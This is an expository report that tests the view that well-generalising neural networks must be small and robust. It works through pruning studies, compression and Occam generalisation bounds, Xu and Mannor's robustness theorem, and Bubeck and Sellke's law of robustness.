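# Must neural networks that generalise well be compact and robust? Model size, overfitting, fragility and pruning

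## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program runs labelled examples through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The aim is generalisation, which means giving right answers on examples not used in training. For a long time, the standard view in machine learning was that, to generalise well, a network should have no more weights than the task needs.

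That answer rests on roughly the following view. Surplus weights let a network fit chance features of its training data. Such a network does badly on new data, and it is also brittle, because a function that fits every chance feature has to change sharply over short distances. A network that generalises well must therefore be small and smooth, and removing weights from an oversized network can repair it.

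This sounds like one idea, but it contains five claims:

1. Larger networks overfit more.
2. Overfitting makes a network fragile.
3. A network that generalises well must be compact.
4. A network that generalises well must be robust.
5. Pruning, the removal of weights, restores both accuracy on new data and robustness.

Some of the five claims could be true while others are false. Claim 4 does not follow from claim 2, because claim 2 is about overfitted networks and claim 4 is about networks that generalise well. Even if every overfitted network were fragile, every network that generalises well could be fragile too, for some other reason. A single exception would refute claim 3, which uses the word "must", but not claim 1, which describes a trend across sizes. Claim 5 is about pruning as a remedy. Pruning might help a network even if its size did not cause the problem, and it might fail even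 if size was the cause, since the remaining weights were trained alongside the ones removed.

### Where the view comes from

Its statistical root is the bias-variance trade-off. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, considered what happens when one trains the same network design again and again, each time on a fresh training set from the same source. The outputs for a given input x will scatter, and their average may also miss the best possible prediction. Write f(x) for the output of one trained network, m(x) for the average output over all training sets, and g(x) for the best possible prediction. Then

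average of (f(x) − g(x))² = (m(x) − g(x))² + average of (f(x) − m(x))²

where (m(x) − g(x))² is the squared bias and the average of (f(x) − m(x))² is the variance. A network with a single hidden unit (a node between input and output) can represent few functions, so its bias is likely to be high. Extra hidden units bring the bias down until the network passes through every training point. At that stage, Geman and colleagues warned, there is a danger of high variance, because the function depends heavily on which examples happened to turn up.

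Their own experiments only partly support the warning. On an artificial task with 100 training points, a network with 15 hidden units did best when the boundary between the two classes was clean, but a network with a single hidden unit did best once they blurred it. On handwritten digits with about a fifth of the pixels flipped, bias fell and variance rose as they added hidden units, except that variance dipped in the largest networks. They attributed the dip to convergence problems and perhaps to stopping training early. Later experimenters found that test error can fall again once networks grow well past the size that fits every training example, a pattern called double descent. The early stopping makes it hard to tell whether the 1992 dip is an example of this.

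The other root is Occam's razor, the preference for the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. *Optimal Brain Surgeon* (Hassibi, Stork and colleagues) applies it to models, arguing that if two have the same error on the observed data, the one with fewer parameters should do better on new data. The rule does not cover a small network that fits the training data worse than a big one. Another version of the razor does not count parameters. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Rissanen, who in 1986 recast simplicity as minimum description length, roughly the number of bits needed to write the model down.

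The best-known early work on pruning, *Optimal Brain Damage* by Le Cun, Denker and Solla, draws on both ideas. It treated it as known from theory and experience that, for a fixed amount of training data, networks with too many weights generalise poorly, and it sought a principled way to choose which weights to delete. Deleting the smallest weights is not always safe, because even a small weight can matter a great deal if the training error curves steeply around it. At the end of training the error is at a local minimum, where its slope is zero, so the paper estimated the increase in training error from deleting a weight u by its "saliency", h·u²/2, where h is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. The method is to train the network, compute every saliency, delete some of the weights with the lowest saliencies, retrain, and repeat.

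They tried it on a digit recogniser with 2,578 free parameters, using about 9,300 training images and 3,350 test images. After they deleted about 1,500 parameters (roughly 60%) and retrained the network, the error on both training and test images was almost the same as before. Together with an earlier round of cuts by hand, this shrank the network by a factor of more than eight, and its recognition accuracy rose slightly. This is good evidence that most of the weights were dispensable, but weaker evidence that they had been doing harm, because removing harmful weights would be expected to lower the test error, which mostly stayed flat.

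*Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, a rival to Optimal Brain Damage that also takes account of how weights interact and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. In a later comparison on a 64-weight network, Hassibi and colleagues found that their method lowered test error until 22 weights were gone, whereas Optimal Brain Damage with retraining raised it on average. They suspected that this was because retraining put the noise of the training set back into the network. So in the 1990s the effect of pruning on generalisation depended on how one pruned. Hassibi and Stork listed the aims of pruning as better generalisation, simpler networks, lower hardware and storage needs, faster further training and, in some cases, the extraction of rules; they did not list robustness.

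The idea of fragility came from a separate literature on sensitivity. Fu and Chen (1993), in *Sensitivity analysis for input vector in multilayer feedforward neural networks*, derived a network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, as a measure of its response to small input changes. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, cite them for the claim that fewer nodes mean lower sensitivity, though their own experiments found the opposite. In their abstract, Fu and Chen only list the number of nodes as one of several influences on sensitivity, along with the weights, the layers and the shape of the units' response, and do not say whether more nodes raise or lower it.

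Two years later, Dimopoulos, Bourret and Lek set out the whole chain of reasoning in *Use of some sensitivity criteria for choosing networks with good generalization ability*. They wrote that overfitting appears when a network is more complex than the system it models, that a small input change then causes a large output change, and that this is why people had proposed methods for optimising network size. To test just one link in this chain, they trained a network 50 times from different random starting weights on each of four curve-fitting tasks, and compared the sensitivity of the trained networks with their error on held-out data. Their own sensitivity index correlated with that error at between 0.66 and 0.96, while the correlation for a plain sum of squared derivatives ranged from 0.09 to 0.87. The result links smoothness to generalisation, but it does not show the effect of size because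 all the networks had the same architecture.

### The terms, on one small classifier

An example network sorts 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits into ten classes. It has 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. Including a threshold for each hidden and output unit, it has 79,510 parameters. It trains on 10,000 images, 200 of which are mislabelled.

Its training error is the share of those 10,000 images on which its answer differs from the label, and its test error is the share it gets wrong among new images from the same source. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. A network can have a smaller gap than another and still have a higher test error. If this network has a training error of 0% and a test error of 4%, its gap is 4 points, while a network with errors of 5% and 6% has a gap of only 1 point but is the worse classifier. "Generalises well"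 can mean having a small gap or a low test error, and some of the disagreements about claims 3 and 4 arise because researchers measured different ones.

A training error of 0% means that the network has fitted every training label, including the 200 wrong ones. This is called interpolation. Many people have equated it with overfitting. Gupta and colleagues, for example, quote a standard statistics textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, in which a model with zero training error "is overfit to the training data". This report uses overfitting more narrowly, to mean fitting accidents of the training sample in a way that raises test error. Detecting it requires a comparison, for instance with the same network earlier in training. Geman and colleagues made that comparison and found overfitting in a network of just four hidden units. Its error on held-out digits was lowest after about 100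 training steps and then rose, while its fit to the training data kept improving. A large network can interpolate without overfitting if its test error does not suffer. A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to interpolate.

Compact also has two senses, few parameters or a short description. Take a network with a million weights of which all but a thousand are zero, and store each weight in 32 bits:

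- Every weight in full: 1,000,000 × 32 = 32,000,000 bits.
- Only the non-zero weights, with 20 bits each for their positions: 1,000 × (20 + 32) = 52,000 bits.

The network is large when measured by its number of weights, but some 600 times smaller when measured by the length of its description. Le Cun and colleagues called the number of non-zero parameters a "time-honored (albeit inexact)" measure of complexity, and suggested that the networks likely to generalise are those one can describe in few bits. Their digit recogniser had about 100,000 connections but only 2,578 parameters, because many connections shared a value.

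Compressibility is the extent to which one can thin or shorten a trained network with little change in what it computes. One can measure it by the number of weights left after pruning or by the share left, and the two measures can disagree. Kuhn and colleagues pruned image classifiers of increasing width and found that the wider ones kept more weights but a smaller fraction of them, so the wider networks were more complex by the first measure and simpler by the second. The number left can also vary much less than the starting size. In *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise* (2023), Arora, Irto and colleagues pruned digit classifiers to whatever size gave the lowest test error. A network of 45,200 parameters ended with about 6,100, and one of 8.8 million with about 17,100.

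Fragility needs the most care, because a network can be fragile to changes in its input, its data source or its weights. An input change may be random noise or the worst change an attacker can find. To test the worst case, one fixes a limit ε and searches for an altered image x′, within ε of the original x, that maximises the network's error. A network that still gives the right answer has adversarial robustness at that limit. A change of data source (distribution shift) could mean digits from a different scanner, or from a country where people cross their sevens. A change in the weights could be rounding, random noise or deletion. Pruning deletes weights, so a network that tolerates heavy pruning is by definition robust in that sense, but this does not show whether it is robust to altered images.

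The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change anywhere in the input space. It can be used to guarantee that small input changes leave the answer the same. For example, if the score for "7" leads every other score by at least 2, and no such lead can change by more than 10 per unit of input change, then no alteration smaller than 0.2 can change the answer. The lead matters as much as the constant, because multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both by ten and leaves every decision the same. The number of units does not determine the constant. Ignoring the unit's own curve, one hidden unit with an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 1 gives a slope of 10, while a thousand units with weights of 0.1 and 0.01 give a combined slope of 1. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness (2021) even links smooth fits of noisy data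 to having more parameters.

Adversarial training is a direct way to make a network robust to altered inputs. At each step, the program alters the training images to raise the network's error, then trains the network on the altered images. Model size can affect networks trained this way differently from ordinary ones, so results for the two should be considered separately.

Pruning is unstructured when it removes individual weights and structured when it removes whole units, or whole filters in networks that scan an image with small patterns. Deleting 20 of the 100 hidden units in the digit classifier removes 15,900 parameters and leaves a smaller, ordinary network. Setting the 15,900 smallest weights to zero gives the same sparsity, 20%, but the network keeps its shape. Most researchers then fine-tune the network by training the remaining weights further. This complicates claim 5, because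 any improvement may come from the deletion or from the extra training, and the experience of Hassibi and colleagues suggests that the two can have opposite effects.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

Claims 3 and 4 contain the word "must", so they need to be tested with proofs and counterexamples. A single network that generalises well but is not compact, or not robust, refutes the corresponding claim, though a weaker version ("usually", "other things equal") could still be true. Proofs are also relevant to claims 1 and 2, because they show how smooth a network of a given size can be when it fits noisy labels.

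To test claim 1, researchers need to train one design at many sizes, keep everything else fixed and measure test error. If they also measure fragility, they can learn whether larger networks are more fragile, but this alone doesn't test claim 2. For that, they need to vary overfitting while keeping size fixed, for example by changing the number of wrong labels or the length of training.

Surveys of many trained networks show whether compact or smooth networks tend to generalise better. This provides evidence on the weaker versions of claims 3 and 4, but a correlation doesn't establish the cause. Testing claim 5 requires pruning experiments, some measuring test error and others measuring fragility. The useful comparisons are with an unpruned network that got the same extra training and with a small network trained from scratch. Language models are relevant to all five claims because most of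 the older evidence comes from image classifiers a tiny fraction of their size.

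## What proofs say about compactness, robustness and generalisation

Most theorems about generalisation have the same form: if a trained network has some property, its test error is probably close to its training error. Claims 3 and 4 are in the opposite direction, that a network that generalises well must be compact and that it must be robust. A theorem of the usual form can therefore be true and give useful bounds on test error without supporting either claim.

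### The Occam bound

The theorem closest to claim 3 is a formal version of Occam's razor. Suppose that, before seeing any data, one fixes a code in which each string of K bits stands for a network. There are 2^K such strings, so the code covers at most 2^K networks. For any one of these networks, the training error is an estimate of the test error from a sample of n examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sampling, the chance that the test error exceeds the training error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²).

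Training complicates this, because it selects a network after seeing the data, and may select one whose error on this particular sample is misleadingly low. The remedy is to ask how likely it is that any of the 2^K networks is off by more than t. That probability is at most the sum of the individual ones, 2^K · exp(−2nt²). Setting the sum equal to δ and solving for t gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

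test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same formula but replaces K ln 2 with the logarithm of the number of possible networks. For 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the square root works out as follows.

| Description of the network | Bits (K) | Largest gap allowed |
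|---|---|---|
| One million weights at 32 bits each | 32,000,000 | 14.9 |
| A compressed version | 20,000 | 0.37 |
| A more compressed version | 5,000 | 0.19 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 14.9 on the gap is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. With 50,000 training examples, the square root is below 1 only when K is under about 144,000 bits, or 2.9 bits per example. To get a bound below 1 for the digit classifier, which has 79,510 parameters and 10,000 training images, its description would have to be under 29,000 bits, or about a third of a bit per parameter.

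The number of weights does not appear in the formula. The bound is 0.60 for the sparse million-weight network described earlier, which takes 52,000 bits. A network of 1,625 nonzero weights at 32 bits each also takes 52,000 bits and has the same bound. So if Occam's razor supports any version of claim 3, it supports the one about short descriptions. It gives no reason to prefer a network with few parameters over a large one that compresses to the same length.

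Any code will do, provided it is chosen before seeing the data. Otherwise one could train a network, assign it the string "1", and claim a one-bit description. The description length K need not be known in advance. If no string in the code is the beginning of another, one can give each network a share δ · 2^(−K) of the permitted failure probability and get the same formula. Such a code amounts to a prior guess about which networks are likely, because giving some networks short strings leaves only longer strings for the rest.

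The bound is also one-sided. A small K guarantees a small gap, but when K is large the gap could be large or small. The true gap of the million-weight network in the table could be zero.

### Finding short descriptions of real networks

Training produces millions of 32-bit numbers, so using the bound requires a much shorter description of what they compute. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, found a reason to expect that one exists. They trained VGG-19, an image classifier with 19 layers of weights, on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, then added random noise to the input of one layer at a time. The noise was a tenth as large as the layer's normal input, and its effect shrank rapidly as it passed through the later layers.

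Their explanation is geometric. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. If a matrix keeps one direction out of 100 and wipes out the others, an input along that direction passes through unchanged, but random noise spreads evenly over all 100 directions and loses, on average, 99% of its squared length. Trained layers behave like a milder version of this matrix, because their usual inputs line up with the directions they amplify most.

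A network that damps random noise will also damp the errors from a rough approximation of its weights, as long as those errors resemble random noise. To get errors of this kind, Arora and colleagues fix a set of random matrices, filled with +1s and −1s, before training. After training, they store only the overlap of each weight matrix with each random matrix, one number per pair, and rebuild an approximate weight matrix from these. The random matrices add no bits to the description because they belong to the code. If there are q stored numbers, each rounded to one of r values, the description takes q · log₂ r bits and a version of the Occam bound applies. However, the bound also counts a training image as an error if the original network gets it right by only a small lead.

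The later layers of VGG-19 compressed well. One layer with 2,359,296 weights had an effective size of about 22,700, just under 1% of its real size. The early layers did not compress, and one with 589,824 weights had an effective size of about 3.5 million, nearly six times its real size. These figures omit constants and factors for depth, so they are only good for rough comparison. But the bound is still vacuous, because an effective size of 3.5 million in a single layer is already far too large for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

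The bound was still an improvement. Earlier bounds multiplied together the largest amount by which each layer can stretch its input, which gives an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. On the same network, the best of them gave an effective size of about 10¹⁵, much worse than simply counting the weights. The new bound is better because it relies on noise stability, which describes the effect of an ordinary random disturbance, instead of a Lipschitz constant, which describes the effect of the worst possible one. This also bears on claim 4, because the proof uses robustness to random noise inside the network, a much weaker property than adversarial robustness.

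Arora and colleagues point out that their theorem limits the test error of the compressed network, whereas people use the original. Compression keeps the outputs nearly the same on the training images, but the two networks might disagree on new ones. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021), in *Compression Implies Generalization*, solved this problem by requiring more of the compression method. In the simplest version of their theorem, the method makes random choices that do not depend on the data, and for any single input, inside or outside the training set, it must preserve the output with probability at least 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. The two networks therefore agree on nearly all new data, and a bound on one carries over to the other. Grønlund and colleagues show that a fuller version of the theorem extends the 2018 bounds to the original network. Ordinary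 pruning comes with no such guarantee, so bounds that rely on it still apply only to the pruned network.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) ran existing compression methods on networks and counted the bits, instead of trying to prove that a short description exists. They began with LeNet-5, a classifier with 431,000 parameters, trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. They pruned all but 1.5% of its weights and rounded each remaining weight to one of 16 values. The compressed network took up 8.1 KiB (1 KiB is 8,192 bits).

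They then shortened the description further using PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a network's average error under random changes to its weights instead of the error of one exact network. If small random changes hardly affect accuracy, the exact weights contain more detail than the network needs, and the excess does not count towards the effective size. This brought the effective size down to 6.23 KiB and the bound on test error to 46%.

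Zhou and colleagues' larger test was on ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They pruned two thirds of the weights from a MobileNet, an already small design, and reached an effective size of 350 KiB. The bound on its test error was 96.5%. Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound carries some information, but it is far above the pruned network's actual error on held-out images, which was about 40%. Reaching 96.5% required a sharper formula than the simple Occam bound above, which would add 91 percentage points to a training error of 35% and so exceed 100%. For AlexNet, an older classifier with 61 million parameters, they could not get the bound below 100% with the compression methods then available.

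They also proved that overfitting, by which they mean the generalisation gap, limits how far a network can be compressed. If a network is right more often on training examples than on new ones, then whether it gets an example right is some evidence about whether that example was in the training set. The network must therefore hold information about its training set. The minimum amount grows with the number of training examples and depends on the size of the gap.

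To see this in practice, they trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 several times, each time replacing a different share of the labels with random ones, and it always reached 100% training accuracy. They could then remove half the weights from each trained network with almost no loss of training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. When they removed more, accuracy fell faster the more random the labels were. All these networks had the same number of weights, so the differences came from what they had stored. The experiment covers one architecture and one type of compression, and it measures bits only indirectly, through accuracy after pruning.

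This is closer to a restatement of the Occam bound than to the missing half of claim 3. "A short description implies a small gap" and "a large gap implies a long description" are nearly the same statement, and neither implies that a network with a small gap must have a short description.

### Tighter bounds, and whether they explain anything

Lotfi and colleagues obtained shorter descriptions by changing how the network trains. Ordinary training can move each of D weights independently. They choose d random directions in the space of all weights, with d much smaller than D, and let training move the network only along those. In symbols,

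θ = θ₀ + Pw

where θ is the list of D weights, θ₀ their random starting values, P a fixed random matrix and w a list of d numbers to be learned. Since θ₀ and P predate the data, only w needs describing. They round the entries of w to a few levels, which they learn during training, and give the common levels shorter codes.

Suppose a network of a million weights trains along only 3,000 directions, with eight levels and an average of two bits per entry. By their formula, the description takes at most 6,226 bits, with 6,000 for the entries and 226 for the levels and their frequencies. With 50,000 examples, the square root in the Occam bound is then 0.21, compared with 14.9 for the same network written out in full. But a network confined to so few directions may fit the training data less well, so one has to find the number of directions, d, that minimises the sum of the training error and the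 square root.

Their bounds on test error, next to the earlier ones from pruning, were as follows.

| Dataset | Zhou and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 46% | 11.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91.6% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of photographs) | 100% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of photographs) | 100% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes of photographs) | 96.5% | 93.5% |

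Using part of the training data to design the code and the rest to compute the bound can give much lower values, such as 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet. Lotfi and colleagues regard these bounds as less informative. They did about as well by training a network on the first part and testing it on the second, and a good score on held-out data shows that a network generalises but not why.

They do argue that compressibility alone is enough to account for many features of generalisation, because their data-independent bounds changed in the same direction as real test error in two experiments. When they shuffled the pixels of every image, which destroys the local patterns that image classifiers rely on, the trained networks became less compressible and the bound got worse. When they started from a network already trained on other images, the bound improved.

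Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, disagree. They argue that a tight bound can still explain little, and that the tightest compression bound falls short in both of its parts, the fit to the data and the complexity term. Their argument is part of a wider complaint about measures computed from a trained network's weights. For example, one well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was almost the same for a ResNet-50 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors clearly differed.

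The bound that did follow the difficulty of the data in Zhang and Louis's experiments does not use the trained weights. It depends on the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights would fit the training set. This is still a form of Occam's razor, because one can give short codes to the functions that random weights produce often and long codes to the rest. But it makes simplicity a property of the function and the network's design, not of the particular weights that training found. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that such a bound therefore cannot reflect any effect of how the network was trained.

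Researchers have since applied compression bounds to language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), by much of the team behind the 2022 bounds, reported that larger models were more compressible and had better bounds. A rough calculation shows why larger models need not have worse bounds. A common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computing is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each parameter is rounded to 4 bits, describing the model takes 0.2 bits per training token. If tokens were independent examples, which they are not, the square root in the bound would be about 0.26 for a model of any size. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), by Finzi and colleagues, accounts for the dependence between tokens and finds that two other terms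 in the bound, the variability of the loss and the damage from rounding, shrink as models grow. So the theory of description length, which people once took as an argument for small networks, can favour large ones if the data grow in proportion.

### Robustness as Xu and Mannor define it

The best-known theorem linking robustness to generalisation comes from Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*. They divide the space of all possible labelled examples into K cells (K now counts cells, not bits) and fix this division before seeing any data. A learning method is robust in their sense if, whenever a training example and some other possible example fall in the same cell, the network's loss on the two differs by at most ε. The loss is any measure of error with a maximum M, so for answers that are simply right or wrong, M = 1. If the method is robust, then with probability at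 least 1 − δ,

|test loss − training loss| ≤ ε + M · √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n)

The proof separates two sources of error. The loss on a new example can differ from the loss on a training example in the same cell by at most ε. The share of training examples in each cell may also differ from the cell's true probability, and the square-root term limits the total of those differences. For right-or-wrong answers, each cell counts as much in this term as four bits did in the Occam bound. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.17 for a thousand cells, and the bound is vacuous above about 36,000 cells.

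The number of cells quickly exceeds that allowance as the number of inputs grows. Suppose there are two classes and each pixel's range is split into a dark half and a light half. Fourteen pixels give 2 × 2¹⁴ = 32,768 cells, and a fifteenth takes the total past the limit. The digit images, with 784 pixels, would need more than 10²³⁶ cells. Halves are also far too coarse for most networks, whose output can change a good deal between light grey and white. Fewer cells can be enough if real images occupy only a small part of the space, but then somebody has to show how small that part is.

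Xu and Mannor apply the theorem to neural networks with a limit on the total size of the weights entering each unit. If that total is at most α, the response of each unit has slope at most β, and there are d layers, then cells of width γ give ε = (αβ)^d · γ. As they remark, the number of hidden units has no effect, so widening the network does not loosen the bound as long as the total for each unit stays within α. This is a second theorem that does not depend on the number of parameters. But each layer multiplies ε by αβ, so a deep network needs much finer cells when αβ is above 1. With α = 2, β = 1 and three layers, keeping ε at 0.1 requires cells of width 0.0125, or 80 steps per pixel.

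Their paper also shows that a learning method generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust". A method is weakly robust if, as the amount of data grows, there are collections of test sets, with total probability approaching 1, on which the average loss is no higher than the training loss in the limit. The result looks like a proof of claim 4, but this definition does not mention nearby inputs or cells.

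The proof that weak robustness is equivalent to generalisation is correct and short. The average loss on a large fresh test set is almost always close to the expected loss. If a method is weakly robust, that average is no worse than the training loss, so the expected loss is no worse either, and the method generalises. If it is not weakly robust, then for arbitrarily large n there is a fixed chance that fresh data give a clearly higher average loss than the training data, so the expected loss is higher too, and the method does not generalise. But weak robustness is close to a restatement of generalisation. It means robustness to swapping one typical sample for another from the same source, which even a network that always answers "7" has.

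Even the stronger version with cells differs from adversarial robustness. In one of Xu and Mannor's examples, a classifier divides the space of images into cells and labels each cell by majority vote among the training images in it. This classifier is perfectly robust by their definition, with ε = 0, because its answer never varies within a cell. But if an image lies right beside a cell's boundary, an arbitrarily small alteration can change its class.

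The theorem does show that adversarial robustness on the training set is sufficient for a small generalisation gap, given enough data to fill the cells. If no alteration smaller than γ changes the network's answer on any training example, one can use cells of width γ and again set ε = 0. For images of ordinary size, however, filling the cells would take more data than anyone could collect.

### Whether good generalisation requires either property

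Simple counterexamples refute three of the possible readings of claims 3 and 4. The first reading measures compactness by the number of parameters. If we add a million hidden units with outgoing weights of zero to any network that generalises well, it computes the same function and has the same test error, but it is no longer small.

A classifier can generalise perfectly without being robust. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and x₂ is always 0. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + 1000·x₂ makes no errors on this source. Yet changing x₂ by 0.0011 can flip its answer, even though the two classes are a distance of 2 apart. More training would not help, because x₂ is 0 in every example and so the training error does not depend on the weight given to x₂. This classifier has only two weights, so the example also shows that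 a very compact model can lack adversarial robustness.

A network can generalise well without having a short description in absolute terms. Suppose a source draws from a million possible inputs with equal probability, and the label of each input was fixed in advance by a coin toss. A network that trains on 20 million examples will almost certainly see every input and can memorise all the labels. Its test error is then zero, yet no description much shorter than a million bits can reproduce its answers.

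A weaker version of claim 3 still holds. In the coin-toss example, the description is long but short relative to the 20 million examples, and the Occam bound is 0.13. Good networks are also compressible, in one sense, whenever their task is simple. A network with a test error of 1% gives the correct label on 99% of inputs, so any short rule that produces the correct labels also describes the network's outputs to within 1%. Compressibility in this sense follows from the task being simple and the network having learned it, whatever the network's size. However, pruning or rounding the weights may not find the short description.

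An older theorem shows that generalisation implies compression of the training set, rather than the network. Arora and colleagues note that learning theorists traditionally used "compression" this way, and cite Littlestone and Warmuth, who introduced the idea in 1986. A learner has a sample compression scheme of size k if it can discard all but k of its training examples and still recover the labels of the rest. For example, to learn a cut-off point on a line, it only needs to keep the nearest example on each side of the cut.

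Such a scheme guarantees generalisation, since the discarded examples act as a test set. If the rule rebuilt from k examples makes no mistakes on the other n − k, its test error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(ln C(n, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n. For 100 examples out of 50,000 this is about 1.4%. The rule could be a network with a billion weights and the figure would be the same.

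Moran and Yehudayoff proved the converse in 2016, in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*. Every learnable family of two-way classifiers has a compression scheme whose size depends on the family but not on the amount of data. This is the nearest thing in the theory to "must be compact", but it falls short of claim 3. The theorem limits the number of examples that the scheme keeps, not the size of the network, and the rule that the scheme rebuilds need not be the network that training produced. "Learnable" here also means learnable from every possible source of data. The guaranteed size of the scheme can grow exponentially with the richness of the family. For the family of all functions that a large modern network can represent, it would normally exceed the size of the training set, so the theorem has no practical content for such networks.

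The Occam bound holds for every network in a set at once, a property theorists call uniform convergence. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter constructed cases in which a trained classifier generalises well, but any uniform convergence bound applied to the classifier itself is nearly vacuous at best.

In one of their cases, each input has a small part that indicates the class and a very large part that is random noise. The trained classifier learns the useful part, along with traces of the noise in each training example. Those traces hardly matter on new data, because fresh noise has almost no overlap with the old. Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives a data set that was just as likely to turn up, but the classifier gets every example in it wrong. A uniform bound has to hold for every pairing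 of a typical data set with a classifier that training might produce, including the classifier trained on the reversed version of that data set. In that pairing, the error on the data set is 100% while the error on new data is close to zero, so the bound has to allow for a gap of nearly 100 percentage points.

These are constructed cases, and the result concerns bounds that limit the gap in both directions. Zhang and Louis cite a related finding by Gastpar and colleagues (2023) that no bound can be uniformly tight for overparameterised networks. Compression can sometimes avoid the problem by replacing the trained classifier with a simpler one without the traces of noise. For an uncompressed network, a vacuous bound is not evidence of overfitting, because networks that generalise almost perfectly can also have vacuous bounds.

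## What proofs say about size, noise and fragility

Compression bounds and related bounds limit the gap between training and test error, but they have little bearing on what happens when somebody alters the inputs. Other theorems limit how smooth or robust a network can be once it has fitted noisy labels. In the best known of these, small networks have to be steep, so size has the opposite effect to the one the old view predicts.

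### The law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) considers n training examples, each with an input of d numbers and a noisy label between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the variance of the label for a given input, averaged over inputs, which equals the mean squared error of the best possible prediction. If the true labels are −1 and +1 and a random 2% of examples have the wrong sign, σ² is about 0.08. On a large training set, a network with a squared training error clearly below 0.08 must have fitted some of the wrong signs.

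They proved that if a network with p parameters has a training error of at most σ² − ε, then, with high probability,

Lipschitz constant ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p), up to constant and logarithmic factors

This holds for every setting of the p parameters at once, so it does not matter how they were trained. For the MNIST digits, with n = 60,000 and d = 784, the square root has the following values.

| Parameters (p) | √(nd/p) |
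|---|---|
| 60,000 (one per image) | 28 |
| 1.2 million (20 per image) | 6.3 |
| 47 million (784 per image) | 1 |

The values show only the scale, because they leave out ε/σ, the constants and the logarithms. The theorem assumes inputs with a length of about 1. Two random inputs are then about 1.4 apart, and a function that rises from −1 to +1 between them needs a slope of at least 1.4, so a fit with a value near 1 is about as smooth as possible. For the digit classifier with 79,510 parameters and 10,000 training images, the square root is 9.9, and reducing it to 1 would take about 100 times as many parameters.

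The theorem depends on isoperimetry, a condition on the source of the inputs. A source is isoperimetric if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L,

probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more ≤ 2 · exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

where c is a fixed number. In many dimensions, this means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. With c = 1 and d = 784, a function of slope 1 strays from its average by 1 or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−392). For a function of slope 28 the formula gives a number above 1, which is no restriction at all. Suitably scaled Gaussian noise is isoperimetric, as are points spread evenly over a sphere, and the theorem also covers mixtures of several such sources.

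The proof starts with a single function f, fixed before the data are drawn, and random labels of +1 or −1. To fit the labels, f must equal +1 on about half of the inputs and −1 on the rest. Because these values are 2 apart, at least one of them is 1 or more away from the average of f, and isoperimetry makes f unlikely to take that value. The probability that f takes it on all of the roughly n/2 inputs with that label is about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

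For a set of N functions, adding the probabilities as in the Occam bound shows that the chance that any of them fits is at most N · exp(−nd/L²). This is tiny unless ln N is at least about nd/L². If we round each of a network's p parameters finely, the network can compute a set of functions for which ln N is about p, up to logarithmic factors. A fit therefore requires p to be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p). For labels that are only partly noise, the full proof shows that f must correlate with the noise if its training error is below σ², and then limits that correlation in the same way.

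The law depends on the length of a network's description, since ln N also appears in the Occam bound. It therefore needs a limit on the size of the weights, because a single number with unlimited digits could encode every function one might want. Bubeck and Sellke also give a version for sparse networks, where the number of nonzero weights replaces p, apart from a logarithmic factor. So a network that fits noise cannot be both smooth and compact, whether compact means having a short description or few nonzero weights. If someone prunes 90% of the weights and the network still fits the noise, the lower limit on its Lipschitz constant rises by a factor of about 3.2. The law also applies to distillation, which is training a small network to imitate a large one.

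The same calculation gives a generalisation bound whose main term is L · √(ln N/(nd)). This is smaller than the description-length term in the Occam bound by a factor of about √d/L, which is 28 for a function of slope 1 on 784-dimensional inputs. A long description therefore loosens the bound less if the function is smooth.

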